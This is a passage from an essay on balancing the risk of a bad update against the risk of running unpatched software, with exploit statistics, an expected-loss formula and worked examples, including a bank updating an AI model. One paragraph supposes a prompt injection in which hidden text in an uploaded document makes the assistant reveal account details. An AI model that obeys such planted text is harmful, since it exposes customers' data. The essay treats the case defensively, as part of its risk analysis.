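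In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that people who wait to update are using everyone else as unpaid testers, and argues that this cannot work as a moral system for everyone. Woodruff replied that security companies find much of the malicious code by scanning new packages, and have a financial incentive to do so quickly. This answers the objection well for malicious code, which scanners can often recognise, but less well for an update that breaks something only in real use.

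Paterson would prefer the site that distributes packages to hold each new release for a while before making it public. Scanners could examine the release in the meantime, and a notice to the package's real maintainers might alert them to a release they had not made. Woodruff agreed that this would be better but thought it would be hard to take away instant publication. The Debian operating system already does something similar, with new packages normally spending two to ten days in its "unstable" version before moving to the next stage.

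Any waiting period needs an exception for urgent fixes, but attackers can abuse that exception. Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to programmers, waits three days by default but lets security updates through immediately. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if a maintainer can trigger an instant update, a malicious maintainer can too. Hex, which manages packages for the Elixir programming language, has a better rule. It lifts the wait when the version a customer already has has a security warning, so an attacker can't skip the wait by calling the new version urgent.

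### How soon attackers use a known flaw

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that fixes it. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes Google's November 2026 report that an AI system had turned security patches into working attacks without human help. Attackers may not even need the update. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw concerned and found a way to exploit it, which the programmer could have used well before the public patch.

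Some statistics suggest that customers have almost no time to install a patch before attacks begin. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers put the average time between a patch and the first attack at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch existed. According to *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026), CrowdStrike found that attackers used 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and one of them within 35 minutes.

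These averages mostly describe flaws that attackers chose to use, and most flaws are never used. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with new evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period. Attackers had used 116 of the 495 by the day the flaw was published and another 75 within the following month, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The first attacks on the other 304 came later, and for 55 of those they came more than four years after publication.

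Judging by VulnCheck's figures, the first known attack comes between one day and one month after publication for roughly 0.2% of published flaws. The risk to any particular customer is lower still. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month was about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were being published. But its data end in June, and some attacks are discovered much later, so AI may have had a recent effect that the data don't show.

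A customer should therefore delay most updates and install a few quickly. CISA (2026) took this approach in a June directive on how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. They depend on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four conditions, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported. Agencies must meet the deadlines from December 7, 2026.

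### Calculating the wait

The expected loss from waiting *d* days has two parts:

*L*(*d*) = *b* × *s*(*d*) × *H* + *a* × *d* × *K*

The first part is the risk from the update, where *b* is the chance that the update is bad, *s*(*d*) is the share of bad updates still undiscovered after *d* days, and *H* is the loss from installing a bad update. The second part is the risk from the old version, where *a* is the chance per day that attackers use its flaw against this customer, and *K* is the loss if they do. The formula assumes that customers avoid a bad update once someone has found it. It also adds up the daily risks of attack, which is accurate enough when they are small.

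Suppose one update in 1,000 is bad, and that installing a bad update or being attacked while waiting would each cost $1 million. For a routine release, the chance of attack is 0.001% a day, so each day of waiting adds $10 in expected loss. For an urgent fix to a system on the public internet, the chance is 0.5% a day, which adds $5,000. The shares of bad updates still undiscovered after 7 and 14 days follow Woodruff's estimate, and the other numbers are illustrative.

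| Days waited | Bad updates still undiscovered | Expected loss, routine release | Expected loss, urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | $510 | $5,500 |
| 3 | 30% | $330 | $15,300 |
| 7 | 20% | $270 | $35,200 |
| 14 | 10% | $240 | $70,100 |
| 30 | 10% | $400 | $150,100 |

For the routine release, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first three days, and waiting two weeks is little different from waiting one. Waiting beyond two weeks does more harm than good. Waiting a week is better than installing immediately as long as the daily chance of attack is below about 1 in 8,750.

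The customer should install the urgent fix immediately. Waiting even one day would make sense only if the fix had more than a 1% chance of being bad, ten times the figure assumed here. The risk could be that high if the fix arrived unexpectedly from a supplier that had just reported a break-in.

The customer can sometimes lower the risk from the old version without installing anything, for example by taking the system off the internet. FedRAMP (2026) accepts such measures from cloud providers when they make a flaw unreachable or impossible to exploit automatically. If such a measure cut the daily chance of attack from 0.5% to 0.05%, waiting one day would cost the same $1,000 as installing at once.

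### When the update is a new model

Other customers' experience is less useful for judging a new AI model than a new software package. A malicious package usually harms many of the people who install it, so someone is likely to report it. A new version of Relay might fail only on this bank's refund questions, which no other customer would notice. The bank has to reduce that risk with its own tests.

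Suppose attackers can hide text in an uploaded document that makes Relay reveal account details. Version 3.2 closes this gap but has a 20% chance of disturbing the bank's ordinary tasks, at a cost of $50,000. Two days of testing would find 80% of such problems, and seven days would find 90%. A successful attack would cost $2 million. The same formula gives these illustrative losses:

| Chance of attack through the gap | Install at once | Install after 2 days | Install after 7 days |
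|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day, while few people know about it | $10,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 1% a day, once attackers are using it | $10,000 | $42,000 | $141,000 |

While few people know about the gap, the bank should run its two-day tests and then install the update. Once attackers are exploiting the gap, the bank is better off installing 3.2 untested and accepting some wrong answers about refunds. In both cases, a full week of testing does more harm than it prevents.

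The bank could also stop accepting uploaded documents while it tests. If that removed 95% of the risk of attack and cost $1,000 a day in inconvenience, two days of testing would cost $6,000 in total, even with attackers active. This is better than installing an untested model, and the bank can undo the block in minutes. If Relay were hosted, the developer could do much the same by immediately adding a filter for hidden text and leaving the pinned weights unchanged until customers had tested the replacement.

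The bank would tend to wait too long to install a fix if the gap mainly endangered other people. If criminals could use the bank's assistant to write scam messages to strangers, for example, little of that harm would appear in the bank's own figures. A developer could reasonably set a deadline for installing that kind of fix, as CISA does for federal agencies, even if some customers would prefer another week of tests.
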